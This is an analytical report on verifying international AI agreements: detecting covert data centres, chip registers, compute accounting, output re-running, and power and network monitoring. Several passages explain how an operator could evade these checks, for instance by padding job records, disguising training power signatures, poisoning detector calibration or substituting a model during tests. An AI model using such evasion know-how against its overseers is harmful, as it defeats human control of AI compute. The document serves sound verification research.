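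American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. They found equipment that made little sense for vaccine work, including chambers for testing aerosols, but their hosts denied having a biological weapons programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme the following year, and Russia agreed to further visits. Foreign teams saw some civilian sites, but the negotiations broke down over the military laboratories, which have remained closed to foreign inspectors.

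Biopreparat could hide because tanks that grow bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons. AI chips and weights are at least as flexible. The 1991 visits also suggest that access alone would not have settled the matter, since the experts already knew from Pasechnik what to look for and still met with denials.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, tries to prevent members from hiding banned activity at undeclared sites. Besides routine inspections of declared sites, it lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory, including military bases. The accused state cannot refuse. Only a three-quarters majority of the Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can stop the inspection, and it has 12 hours to do so. The accused state may, however, limit what inspectors see to protect unrelated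 secrets, under rules known as "managed access".

Inspectors must give at least 12 hours' notice before they arrive in the country, and the host can then take up to 108 hours to let them inside the perimeter. Traces of a nerve agent may survive those five days, but a model's weights could be deleted before the inspectors got in.

No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years. Britain did not request one in Russia after the 2018 nerve-agent attack in Salisbury, and nobody requested one in Syria during the long dispute over its incomplete declaration. A government that requests an inspection has to explain its suspicion, which can expose its sources. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state can claim to be innocent, and it may demand an inspection in return. The IAEA's special inspections went unused for much the same reasons.

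New START avoided this by giving each side 18 inspections a year at declared bases. Both governments expected the visits, so neither had to accuse the other of anything. An AI agreement could extend the idea to undeclared places by letting each side pick, say, ten buildings a year to inspect without giving a reason. If a state had one secret data centre among 400 plausible buildings, ten random visits would have only a 2.5% chance of including it, so the verifier would need other evidence of where to look.

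## What would reveal a secret data centre?

A data centre with 100,000 AI chips is hard to hide. It needs about as much electricity as a large steelworks, and much of the equipment that supplies the power and removes the heat stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. A data centre with 10,000 chips could pass for an ordinary factory. To find sites of that size, a verifier would mainly have to follow the chips from the manufacturer to their owners, but companies sold many chips before anyone kept track of them.

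*Verification methods for international AI agreements*, by Akash Wasil and three co-authors, gives an early list of ten methods. A state could use five of them without the other side's permission: satellites and other remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs data, financial records and reports from insiders. Three require permission to inspect data centres, chip factories or AI developers. The other two rely on chips that report their location or activity. Wasil and the co-authors drew the list from published research and informal interviews with experts, and did not test the methods. Other researchers have since used some of the methods, mostly on data centres whose owners were not hiding them.

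### What satellites show

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains how to recognise a large data centre in ordinary daylight images. The analyst needs images in which each pixel covers a square no more than 50 centimetres wide. The main hall is usually the largest building in the area and often has a flat, pale roof. A substation with transformers may stand nearby, and backup generators show up as rows of thin rectangles along the walls. Cooling towers have round fans more than a metre across. A building of similar size with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse.

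None of these signs is certain. In hot, dry countries such as the United Arab Emirates, for example, the substation may be indoors.

The study applied this to two known sites, the Ajman data centre in the United Arab Emirates and Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI runs in Memphis. It found inconsistencies between the companies' announcements and the images, and concluded that nobody should rely only on official timelines, permits and company statements. Satellite images are useful to a verifier because the inspected state does not supply them.

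Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, uses the same approach for its Frontier Data Centers Hub. It combines satellite images with building permits and other public documents to follow the largest American sites and estimate their energy use. Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, so an analyst can estimate how much power a site could use by measuring its cooling equipment. This estimate is an upper limit, since the owner may have installed spare cooling or may not have filled the halls with chips yet.

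Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that it is difficult to tell from a satellite image how many chips a building contains, what type they are or how much power they draw. The Federation of American Scientists study accepts that satellites can't see chips indoors, but argues that images can help check construction and roughly estimate capacity. These positions are compatible. A satellite image can show that a site is probably a large data centre, which is enough to justify further questions, but a verifier can't use it to work out how many chips to expect there.

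Finding a site that nobody has announced is harder. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) used public data to list more than 500 large AI systems built since 2019. By the paper's own estimate, the list covers only 10–20% of existing AI supercomputing capacity. Most of the missing systems are presumably not secret, but their owners have published too little about them, so a secret site would not stand out by being absent from the public record. Intelligence agencies surely know of more systems, because they have better satellites and other sources.

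Buying images of a whole country is also expensive. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, depending partly on resolution. China covers about 9.6 million square kilometres, so one set of images would cost about $144 million even at the lowest price, and the cheapest images may be too coarse to show the cooling fans. A government with its own satellites doesn't pay these prices, but its analysts still need to know where to look first.

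*Verification methods for international AI agreements* calls infrared images particularly promising for finding concealed data centres, because large numbers of chips give off heat that is difficult to mask. However, steelworks, refineries and ordinary data centres are also hot. The study of Ajman and Colossus used daylight images, so it doesn't show how well heat would distinguish an AI site from the sites around it.

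### How much electricity gives a site away

Colossus had about 200,000 chips and needed about 300 megawatts in early 2025, when it was the largest known AI system. That is about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment. At the same rate, 100,000 chips need 150 megawatts and 10,000 chips need 15 megawatts.

A site that draws 150 megawatts uses as much electricity as roughly 125,000 American homes, and it would stand out if it shipped nothing. Some ordinary industry uses that much power or more. A large electric steel furnace can draw over 100 megawatts while it melts scrap, and an aluminium smelter may need several hundred. There are few such plants, the grid operator knows each one, and each receives raw material and ships out metal.

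By contrast, 15 megawatts is a normal load for a medium-sized factory or a commercial data centre, and a large country has thousands of customers in that range. The satellite study concentrated on larger sites, of at least 50–100 megawatts, because smaller ones may be in existing buildings or city centres and lack the usual visible signs.

A site of 15 megawatts could still be dangerous. Running at 40% of their maximum speed, 10,000 H100s would reach California's threshold of $10^{26}$ operations in about 290 days. A leading company would consider this slow, but a defence ministry might be willing to wait.

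More efficient chips make a secret data centre harder to detect from its power use. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* examined a hypothetical American crash programme with about 27 million H100-equivalents and a power demand of about 7.4 gigawatts. That is roughly 270 watts per H100-equivalent, less than a fifth of the rate at Colossus.

| Capacity in H100-equivalents | Power at 1.5 kW each | Power at 0.27 kW each | Time to reach $10^{26}$ operations |
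|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 300 MW | 54 MW | 15 days |
| 100,000 | 150 MW | 27 MW | 29 days |
| 10,000 | 15 MW | 2.7 MW | 290 days |

At the lower rate, a site as capable as Colossus would barely reach the range that the satellite study covers, and 100,000 H100-equivalents would use no more power than an ordinary industrial plant. An inspector who found an unexplained load of 15 megawatts could also infer less about the site's computing capacity. The load could come from 10,000 H100s, or from newer chips with the capacity of about 55,000 H100s, enough to reach the threshold in under two months.

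Efficiency gains help some secret projects more than others. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that the compute used to train the most notable models has grown about fourfold each year since 2010. Chip efficiency has improved much more slowly, so a state that wants its hidden model to match the best public ones needs a larger site every year. A smaller site is enough for a state that only wants a model able to cross a fixed red line, such as carrying out cyberattacks autonomously. Most behavioural red lines are fixed in this way, so power use will become a less reliable sign of a violation over time.

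To use any of these figures, a verifier needs electricity data for individual places. National totals are too coarse to reveal a single data centre, although economists have compared China's energy use with its reported economic growth to argue that the government was exaggerating the latter. A site that draws 150 megawatts all year uses 1.3 terawatt-hours, while China as a whole uses roughly 10,000. Local data come from grid operators, who answer to the state under inspection, or from spying. An agreement could require states to install meters on the supply lines of large industrial sites, but the verifier would need to know which lines to meter.

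Baker and colleagues warn that spreading training over many small sites makes it harder to detect by size. How far training can be dispersed is uncertain. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, reports that the largest successful decentralised training run so far reached only about 0.1% of the scale of leading models. That makes a large dispersed project unlikely for now, but doesn't rule out smaller ones.

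### Equipment, customs and money

A data centre needs large transformers, generators and cooling machines before it can run, and their makers keep records of what they sold and where they delivered it. A verifier could use these records to spot a site while it is still under construction, whereas power readings could reveal it only once the machines are on. The makers also sell to factories, hospitals and ordinary data centres, so an order for cooling towers is weak evidence by itself. The order is more informative if the delivery address doesn't match any declared site, or if the building there has no evident need for so much cooling.

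Customs data can also show when a region imports far more AI chips than its declared data centres can hold, a surplus that needs an explanation. Exporting countries can check on the buyer too. Under the American Blue Lantern programme, officials examine some sales of military technology before they issue a licence, before shipment and again after delivery. But customs data don't include smuggled chips or chips that a country makes at home, as China does.

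Banks could flag unusually large payments for AI hardware, as they already flag suspected money laundering. In the early 2010s, an American bank's report of suspected laundering helped to expose an international bribery scheme, and the authorities seized more than $100 million. Flagging payments would work best when the buyer is a private company rather than the bank's own government, which receives the reports.

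Armies sometimes disclose their purchases. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of AI-related procurement documents that the Chinese military published over three years. They show it acquiring advanced American chips, as well as models trained on American computing power or on the outputs of American models. The documents are unusually direct evidence about a military that otherwise reveals little, but they cover only the contracts it chose to publish, and a programme meant to break an agreement would probably not be among them.

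### Following chips from the factory

The methods above involve finding a building and then checking whether it contains chips. The size of the site matters less with chip tracing, which tracks where each chip went. The UN Scientific Advisory Board names controlling the movement of AI hardware and changing the design of chips as the two ways to use compute for verification.

Tracing chips would require a register of numbered chips like the one in Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement. Nvidia and Huawei design most of the relevant chips, and a few factories make them, mainly those of TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China. Inspectors at the factories would enter each finished chip in the register, and server makers and later owners would report every sale. Inspectors would then check the chips in data centres against the register.

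For a whole country, the result is a balance like the one that nuclear inspectors calculate:

$$U = (B + M + I - X - R) - L$$

Here B is the number of chips in the country when tracing starts, M the number made there, I imports, X exports, R the number inspectors have seen destroyed, L the number they have located, and U the number missing. If a country starts with 1 million chips, makes 200,000, imports 300,000, exports none and destroys 100,000, it should have 1.4 million. If inspectors can locate only 1.38 million, 20,000 are missing, and the verifier can ask about them without knowing where they are.

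Comparing a register of chips with the chips inspectors can locate is the best available check for a hidden site of modest size, because 10,000 registered chips moved there would be unaccounted for wherever the site was. But the register doesn't show what a located chip is computing. A missing chip may also have broken, so owners would have to keep failed chips for inspectors to see.

Chips could also help to prove where they are. A chip with a secret key of its own can sign a reply to a message from a computer at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be. If the reply takes t seconds to come back, the distance is at most

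$$d = \frac{c\,t}{2}$$

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second. A reply within 5 milliseconds puts the chip no more than 750 kilometres away. That can be enough to identify the country but not the building, which makes the method less useful to inspectors but easier for a military to accept. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* cautions that such hardware methods may need more research and don't have the decades of use behind them that satellites have.

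The United States already traces some shipments by simpler means. In August 2025 Reuters reported that American authorities had put location trackers in selected shipments of AI chips, in some cases inside the servers. The Decoder's *U.S. authorities have reportedly embedded secret GPS trackers in shipments* adds that authorities placed some trackers under a court order or with a company's cooperation, while other companies reportedly did not know about them. Trackers can help investigators follow a suspicious sale, but they can't provide a national count of chips because authorities used them only on selected shipments.

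### The chips that nobody traced

The least reliable figure in the balance is B, the number of chips in the country at the start, because before tracing begins nobody has to report resales and the maker may know only the first buyer. Any error in B carries over into U every year until the old chips wear out, so a verifier could count every new chip and still not know whether U is zero or a million.

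Chip smuggling into China shows how large the error can be. American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China have created a market for smuggled ones. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country. Indictments and investigative journalism account for nearly 300,000, and the rest is an estimate of what went undetected.

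The two ends of this range differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents. If the United States and China had begun tracing chips at the start of 2026, American inspectors would therefore have been unsure about more than six times the computing power of Colossus. China could have reduced the uncertainty by declaring the smuggled chips, and an agreement might encourage this with an amnesty for past imports. The inspectors would still have had to judge whether the declaration was complete.

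Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* describes plans for a group of Chinese data centres that would use more than 115,000 restricted chips. Two senior Biden administration officials estimated that there were around 25,000 such chips in all of China. Their estimate is earlier than Epoch AI's and doesn't cover quite the same chips, but if Epoch AI's documented cases are right, it was far too low. Construction of the data centres was under way, so an observer could see the buildings, but there was no direct proof that their owners had the chips or would get them.

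The Bureau of Industry and Security, the American agency that enforces export controls, has also been badly short of money and staff. CNAS (2025), the Center for a New American Security in Washington, found that six news organisations had independently reported large-scale smuggling, totalling tens or hundreds of thousands of chips in 2024 alone. It also found 132 offers of restricted chips in a non-exhaustive search of three Chinese online marketplaces. An agreement backed by both governments, with inspectors in the factories, should work better, but chips smuggled before it took effect would still be unaccounted for.

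### Combining the evidence and sending inspectors

Combining imperfect methods improves detection less when they fail for the same reason. Suppose satellites and electricity data each have a 70% chance of missing a certain 15-megawatt site. If they failed independently, both would miss it 49% of the time. But both would probably fail because the site is small, so the chance that both miss it may be close to 70%. Chip records fail for other reasons, such as an incomplete starting count, so adding them improves the chance of detection more than adding another method that depends on size.

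Inspectors can use evidence that is too weak to prove anything to choose which buildings to visit. In the earlier example, inspectors who picked ten of 400 plausible buildings at random had a 2.5% chance of including the one secret data centre. If power, delivery and satellite records narrowed the list to 40 buildings, they would have a 25% chance of finding it in ten visits, and at ten visits a year they could check all 40 in four years. This works only if the secret site is on the shorter list and stays where it is.

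Inspectors at the site can compare its chips with the register. A short-notice visit can therefore show whether a building is an undeclared data centre, but not which models ran there.

### How much could a covert project keep?

The most detailed public attempt to estimate hidden compute is in *AI 2040*, a scenario released in July 2026 by a group of forecasters called the AI Futures Project. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and monitor each other's chips. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction.

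Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the group thinks the two countries could track down 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in data centres too big to hide, and the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC would lead to most of the others. The countries would then move the chips to licensed sites, where each could monitor what the other was doing.

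The AI Futures Project estimates, in a supplement on covert projects, that China could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute for a secret project without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. A reader quoted this estimate in the discussion below the group's *Plan A*, a post on further research. The group is 80% confident in the range, so Alexander's 1.5% is close to its pessimistic end.

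The estimate assumes that the United States carries out the plan competently and that China diverts chips competently, starting one year before the agreement. A state that started earlier might keep more. Under the condition about unambiguous evidence, American officials could still have strong suspicions that they can't prove.

The percentages are shares of the whole world's compute, so the same hidden compute would be a larger share of China's. If China owned 10% of the world's compute, a hidden 1.4% of the world total would be 14% of China's. Alexander's conclusion that the United States could be confident of seeing at least 98.5% of *China's* chips therefore does not follow.

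In absolute terms, the same discussion gives a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. That is more than seven times the capacity of Colossus in early 2025, and 0.75% of a world total of 200 million, roughly what the scenario assumes for early 2029. A commenter, apparently from the project, points out that the 1.5 million does not yet allow for the chance of detection. This omission is important because even at 0.27 kilowatts each, the chips would need about 400 megawatts. A state might acquire that many chips in secret but be unable to run them all at one site undetected.

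The estimate is the informed guess of a small group. The AI Futures Project says its team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. Nobody can check the range against experience, because no state has yet had to hide AI chips from an inspection system like this one. The smuggling figures are a reason for caution about the sales records in particular, because inspectors would have to use those records to find chips that were sold illegally.

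Whether 1.5 million hidden H100-equivalents would be acceptable depends on the agreement's purpose. The AI Futures Project mainly wants to stop a secret project from overtaking everyone else. It estimates that rapid, self-reinforcing AI improvement would take about six times as long at a project with a tenth of the compute, and Alexander reports that a project with the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. But a project can cross a behavioural red line without overtaking anyone. At 40% of their maximum speed, 1.5 million H100-equivalents would perform $10^{26}$ operations in about two days.

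## How could inspectors tell that a known data centre runs only declared models?

A ministry could run an undeclared model in a data centre that inspectors visit every month, using a few racks among the thousands that serve a declared model. The building, the power supply and the number of chips would all match the declaration. The four-part framework covers this case under claim 2A, that declared clusters have no large undeclared uses.

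Running an undeclared model is much easier to hide than training one. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token, and running the finished model takes about two. Training also uses trillions of tokens, and a model with a trillion weights reaches California's threshold of $10^{26}$ operations after about 17 trillion. The finished model can fit on 16 H100s, which at a tenth of their maximum speed would produce nearly 70 million tokens a day, about as much text as 500 novels. Those 16 chips would be 0.016% of a data centre with 100,000. Many current models use only some of their weights for each token, so they would need even less computing.

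Watching every training run in a data centre isn't enough either, because a model trained elsewhere may be copied there. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest using strong security to keep weights from leaving a data centre, and then monitoring that data centre closely.

Another proposal is to limit the speed of the connections around small groups of chips. In the proposal's example, 128 chips can exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with anything outside the group. The outside link is fast enough for text but too slow for the much larger updates that chips exchange in a big training run. It would also make importing a model slower. If the 128 chips send 10,000 tokens a second at four bytes each, they need a link of 40 kilobytes per second, and a one-terabyte model would take about 290 days to arrive at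 that speed. But an employee could carry the model in on a drive, and the limit is designed to let the chips run any model they already hold.

### Adding up the chip-hours

Compute accounting is the main proposal for checking a known site. It works somewhat like the nuclear material accounts, except that the verifier tracks processing time. Baker and colleagues and Scher and Thiergart both describe versions of it, which come down to four steps:

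1. Inspectors count the chips and multiply by the hours in the period. For 100,000 chips over 30 days, that gives 72 million chip-hours.
2. The operator keeps a record of every job, including the model, the code, the data and the chips it used. It immediately gives the verifier a fingerprint of each record, so that it can't rewrite the record later.
3. The verifier estimates how many chip-hours the declared jobs should have taken and compares the sum with the 72 million, allowing for idle and broken chips.
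4. The verifier picks some of the records at random, re-runs those jobs on equipment that both sides trust, and checks that the results match.

The third step is hard to do precisely. An error of 5% leaves 3.6 million chip-hours unexplained, the equivalent of 5,000 chips running all month. Training a model with $10^{26}$ operations on 5,000 H100s would take about 19 months. But the same chips could hold more than 300 copies of the finished trillion-weight model described above. At the same speed as before, those copies could run about 5,000 AI agents at once, each producing 50 tokens a second. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for the Navier–Stokes problem. An error that is tolerable under a rule on large training runs may therefore be far too large under a rule on what models do.

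Much of the error arises because chips rarely work at full speed, as they wait for data or for each other. The operator knows better than the verifier how fast a job could have run, so it can pad its records by claiming that its software is slow. Baker and colleagues would look for declared work that seems unnecessarily slow, chips that use more power than the work needs, and other physical readings that don't match it. The first test requires a good estimate of the best achievable speed, which they list as an open research problem. Honest operators also repeat some calculations during training to save memory, so repetition doesn't prove padding.

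The essay *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that even totals that separate training from running are too coarse to expose covert use. It proposes a system that captures evidence about individual jobs.

### Re-running a sample

If a share q of the records is false and the verifier checks n of them at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is

$$P = 1 - (1 - q)^n$$

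If 1% of the records are false and inspectors check 300 at random, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. That chance hardly depends on the total number of jobs, so inspectors need to check only a small fraction of them, even though the data centre might process millions in a month.

Sampling works less well against small violations. If only 0.1% of the records are false, 300 checks have a 26% chance of finding one. Because the verifier would draw a new sample every month, it would have a 97% chance of catching a state at least once if the violation continued for a year. To have a 95% chance of detecting a model that accounts for 0.016% of the records in a single month, the verifier would need about 18,700 checks.

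These figures assume that every check of a false record exposes it. If checks succeed only half the time, the 95% in the first example drops to 78%. Inspectors also have to select records in proportion to their chip-hours, rather than giving every record an equal chance. Otherwise, an operator could put a month of hidden work into one enormous record that inspectors would probably never draw.

An operator might also fake a result that passes the re-run without doing the work. Baker and colleagues note that countering this takes additional tests of the code and data. Sampling can't detect a job that has no record. Such a job can only appear as a gap in the totals, so an operator who keeps the gap within the accounting error may escape notice.

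Re-running a company's work means handling its most valuable secrets, so neither side can simply use its own computers. Baker and colleagues propose a small "trusted cluster". The verifier supplies the chips and guards them against tampering. The inspected state controls the room, including every cable, and lets out only a small, agreed amount of information, such as "match" or "no match". The state may also have to line the room with metal to block radio signals.

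*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* (2026) describes a design that does not need powerful chips that both sides trust. Fast hardware re-runs the computations in facilities with no outside connection. Much simpler devices, which each side can secure for itself, calculate the fingerprints, compare results and control what information leaves. A simple device is easier to check for hidden functions than an AI chip with billions of transistors.

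### Is the tested model the one in use?

Re-running can also check whether the model in daily use is the one evaluators tested. Suppose evaluators test a model in the trusted cluster and record the fingerprint of its weights. Months later, the verifier picks some answers the data centre gave to real users. The operator loads an encrypted copy of the weights into the trusted cluster. The cluster confirms the fingerprint, runs the model on the same inputs and compares its answers with the recorded ones. The verifier learns whether the answers match but never sees the weights.

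One obstacle is that the same model often gives different answers to the same question. Most systems choose each token partly at random, and tiny rounding differences between chips can change the choice. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one input, run 1,000 times with the deliberate randomness switched off, still produced 80 different outputs.

Their method has the operator and the verifier use the same random seed, the starting number from which a computer generates its random choices. The verifier then calculates which token the model should have chosen at each point. In their experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly, and where they differed there were usually only two or three plausible alternatives. Within 300 tokens, the method could almost perfectly distinguish the original model from a version made cheaper to run by rounding its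 weights to 4 bits. Checking an answer is also often three to five times as fast as producing it, because the verifier can process the finished text all at once.

Karvonen and colleagues reported results for models such as Llama 3.1 8B, which are much smaller than the leading models. Small changes in settings were harder to detect when honest operators used different types of chip. The method also needs a trusted copy of the right model for comparison. It can confirm only that the recorded answers came from the declared model, and the same chips may have run another model at other times.

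In principle, a zero-knowledge proof could replace the trusted copy. It proves mathematically that a calculation was correct without revealing anything else about it. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that takes about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion weights. At that rate, a 2,000-token answer would take about two months.

A state could also substitute a different model during the test itself. Scher and Thiergart propose running the evaluation in a sealed area of the chip and confirming that the code and weights there match those used in training or daily use. MIRI's *Summary* of their report says this could catch a state that submits a weaker model for the test, but warns that existing chips may not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

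### Evidence from the chips and cables

To check that a data centre runs only declared models, inspectors would need security features that Nvidia, Huawei and Google have all built or announced in some form. One is secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. Another is confidential computing, which runs an agreed program on encrypted data without letting the machine's owner look inside. Baker and colleagues explain how the two could produce a signed certificate for every job, naming the model, code and data. If the system software made these certificates compulsory, the operator couldn't hide a job by leaving it uncertified. The UK AI Security Institute has used some of these features to run confidential safety evaluations in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined.

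A chip's security features can examine its calculations more directly than any other method, but they aren't secure enough yet. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and a competitor's versions of these features. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module despite its high certification. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after a chip leaves the factory, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion. The United States and China also face the problem that the rival's companies may have designed or made the chips.

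Network taps, which record the data passing through a cable, avoid some of this because inspectors can attach them to existing equipment. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes putting one on every cable that carries information between a data centre and the outside world. Each tap stores only fingerprints of the data. An auditor can later demand the original data behind a particular fingerprint from the operator and have a secure facility re-run the work that produced it. If the operator sends different data, the fingerprints won't match.

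The *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* proposal supplies raw evidence for checking declared work. It doesn't specify which work a state should allow, and it doesn't cover undeclared chips. Taps on the outer cables also miss anything that doesn't pass through them. For example, a hidden model could spend a month searching a rival's software for flaws, and an employee could carry out the resulting list on one sheet of paper.

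Cankaya notes in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that operators could also fit taps inside the data centre. These would capture more traffic, especially during training, when thousands of chips constantly exchange data. A model that fits on two servers sends much less between them. A dishonest verifier could also use a tap for spying or sabotage against the inspected state. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on a simple public design and take apart a random sample of the devices. They consider analysing traffic between chips another unsolved problem.

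### Evidence from the power supply

A meter on the power cable doesn't depend on equipment the operator controls, and three papers from late 2026 test how much such a meter can reveal.

During training, chips calculate at high power, then exchange results at lower power, and repeat this about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for this pattern in simulated power readings from a whole data centre. When the operator didn't try to hide training, five-minute recordings were enough to detect at least 96% of training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The most effective disguise, drastically varying the amount of work in each step, hid training in up to 73% of the five-minute recordings. Over a full day, the method still detected at least 87% of the runs disguised this way. In small training experiments, the disguise also raised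 the compute needed for the same result by 93–267%.

These results are encouraging for a rule on training, although the method has not yet been shown to work at a real facility, and other machines with a similar cycle could cause false alarms. The method would be little use for finding a hidden model that only answers requests, because requests arrive and finish at irregular times and so produce no steady rhythm to detect.

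A verifier could instead compare the total energy with the declared work. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026), the same three researchers calculated how much hidden computing this would leave possible. The energy budget allows at most

$$C_{\text{hidden}} = \frac{(r_{\text{high}} - r_{\text{low}})\,C_{\text{declared}} + \Delta E}{r_{\text{hidden}}}$$

where each C is a number of operations, r is the energy per operation and ΔE is the uncertainty about energy that the chip uses for anything else. On an Nvidia A100, declared 16-bit work cost between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, depending mainly on the numbers being multiplied. An operator who runs the work at the low end can claim that it cost the high end. The difference, 1.09 picojoules, is enough for two hidden 8-bit operations at 0.51 picojoules each.

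The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. With both limits applied, the meter in the worst case could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's declared capacity. The figure can exceed 100% because the chip performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones. This worst case is probably too pessimistic, because it combines every advantage for the cheat and its lowest-energy hidden operations only multiply zeros, which achieves nothing. But in a test, Kimpson and colleagues hid work equal to 41% of capacity in a run that used the same total energy as an honest one.

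The researchers lowered the bound to 5.9% by adding several conditions. The verifier has to re-run the declared work, know how fast the chip's clock was running, and assume that the hidden work resembles a real language model they tested, among other conditions. They say that no method of observing the clock is ready for use, and that re-running the work hardly helps without one. They measured individual A100s, an older type of chip, and did not extend the calculation to a whole facility. If the 5.9% held for 100,000 chips, it would leave the equivalent of 5,900 chips unexplained, slightly more than the 5% error would in the earlier example.

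A sensor on each chip gives the verifier more detail. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, clamped a current probe to the supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. He fitted a detector only to permitted work (an idle chip and a model answering requests), so that anything unfamiliar would raise an alarm. The detector caught all 188 short bursts of training mixed into declared work in one test, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

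The operator can attack this method while the verifier records what permitted work looks like. When Kimpson added about 90 seconds of training to the roughly 28 minutes of recordings used to set the alarm level, the detector completely missed one form of hidden training. It still raised no false alarms, so the verifier would have seen nothing wrong. Testing the detector on a known example of training wouldn't have exposed the fault either, because it still detected undisguised training.

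Kimpson's experiment also used a model with only 168 million weights, and an operator who didn't adapt to the detector. More importantly for behavioural red lines, he tested whether hidden training could be detected, not whether running a hidden model could be. A ministry might run a secretly retrained copy of the declared model. Both versions would perform the same kinds of calculation with different numbers, so the current they draw would probably look similar.

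### The pilots in 2026

*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two projects by Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, that go beyond a single chip. Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR, Karvonen and colleagues' method, on a rack of H200s. It is also working on power analysis and memory wipes. A wipe would clear the chips' memory in a way inspectors can confirm, so an operator would have to reload any hidden model, possibly through a monitored cable.

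Lucid Computing, a startup, already operates a test bed with racks of H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded red team, which tries to defeat the system, decides how to test it and publishes the results, including failures. This is a good arrangement because a company that develops a verification method has an interest in seeing it pass.

Amodo reports no results from either project. The published evidence closest to these pilots is Kimpson's experiment, which tested a sensor on a single H200 chip hosted by Amodo, and the DiFR tests, which checked a model's outputs using freely available software. Neither tried to account for everything that a rack of servers did over a month, let alone a data centre with 100,000 chips. Amodo hopes such tools will support the claim, among others, that a data centre is serving a specific model that passed certain evaluations.

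### When the records are secret too

Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that states could not yet verify rules on computing in data centres, but could do so after five years of serious effort. They assumed that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work and that a treaty might cover that work. Their plan includes a data centre, verified by both sides, that checks confidential work without exposing it.

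A commercial operator mainly wants to protect its weights, code and customers' data. An intelligence agency's list of jobs is itself secret. A single prompt might name a target or reveal which foreign system the agency has entered, and a sudden rise in activity could give away an operation. Sensors that help inspectors could also help spies. Kimpson and colleagues cite research in which outsiders worked out a model's structure from a chip's magnetic emissions.

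The agency could keep all its records on the premises and let a trusted cluster there report only whether a sample passed. It would then have to accept equipment supplied by its rival inside one of its most secret buildings, and the rival would have to trust chips that it could inspect only occasionally. Fingerprints from network taps could leave the site with less risk, but they are of little use if the agency refuses an auditor's request for the original data. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. A ministry could, for example, move its ordinary office work to a data centre that inspectors can check fully.

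For whatever stays behind, the state might let inspectors only count the servers and take a power reading, an arrangement modelled on the US-Soviet missile inspections. Inspectors could then account for none of the site's computing. A closed military site with 5,000 chips has 3.6 million chip-hours a month, as much as a 5% error would leave unexplained at a commercial data centre with 100,000 chips.

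## Could insiders, spies or the model's own effects give it away?

Inspectors who are only allowed to count the servers at a military site learn nothing about the models on them, but the people who work there may know. Baker and colleagues treat these people as a separate source of evidence. Large groups struggle to keep secrets, so a verifier should give their members chances to reveal them, on purpose or by accident. States could start this quickly because it needs no new hardware. It could help check all four claims in the framework, since someone has to falsify the declaration, run the hidden job or buy the chips for the secret site.

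### Whistleblowers, interviews and spies

A whistleblower programme relies on employees to report violations. Encrypted messages may not protect them, because the inspected state can film its staff or tamper with their computers. Baker and colleagues would instead require the state to send relevant employees regularly to a nearby office that the verifier has secured. Every visit would last the same length of time, so the state couldn't use a visit's length to identify who had talked.

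At the office, employees could read the parts of the declaration that concern their own work. Even a technician who doesn't know that the state has broken an agreement may well know that a cluster declared idle in March was running all month. To protect trade secrets, both sides would agree in advance on what employees may reveal. Employees could, for example, describe a violation but not hand over weights or code.

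The state could leave the employees who know most off its staff list. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the list against publications and social media, and testing whether a supposed chip engineer knows about chips. Any impostors could also expose the deception. These methods work better for a declared data centre than for a secret one, whose staff the verifier can't ask for. There, the verifier would have to hope for a tip from a builder, a guard, an accountant or a supplier's employee.

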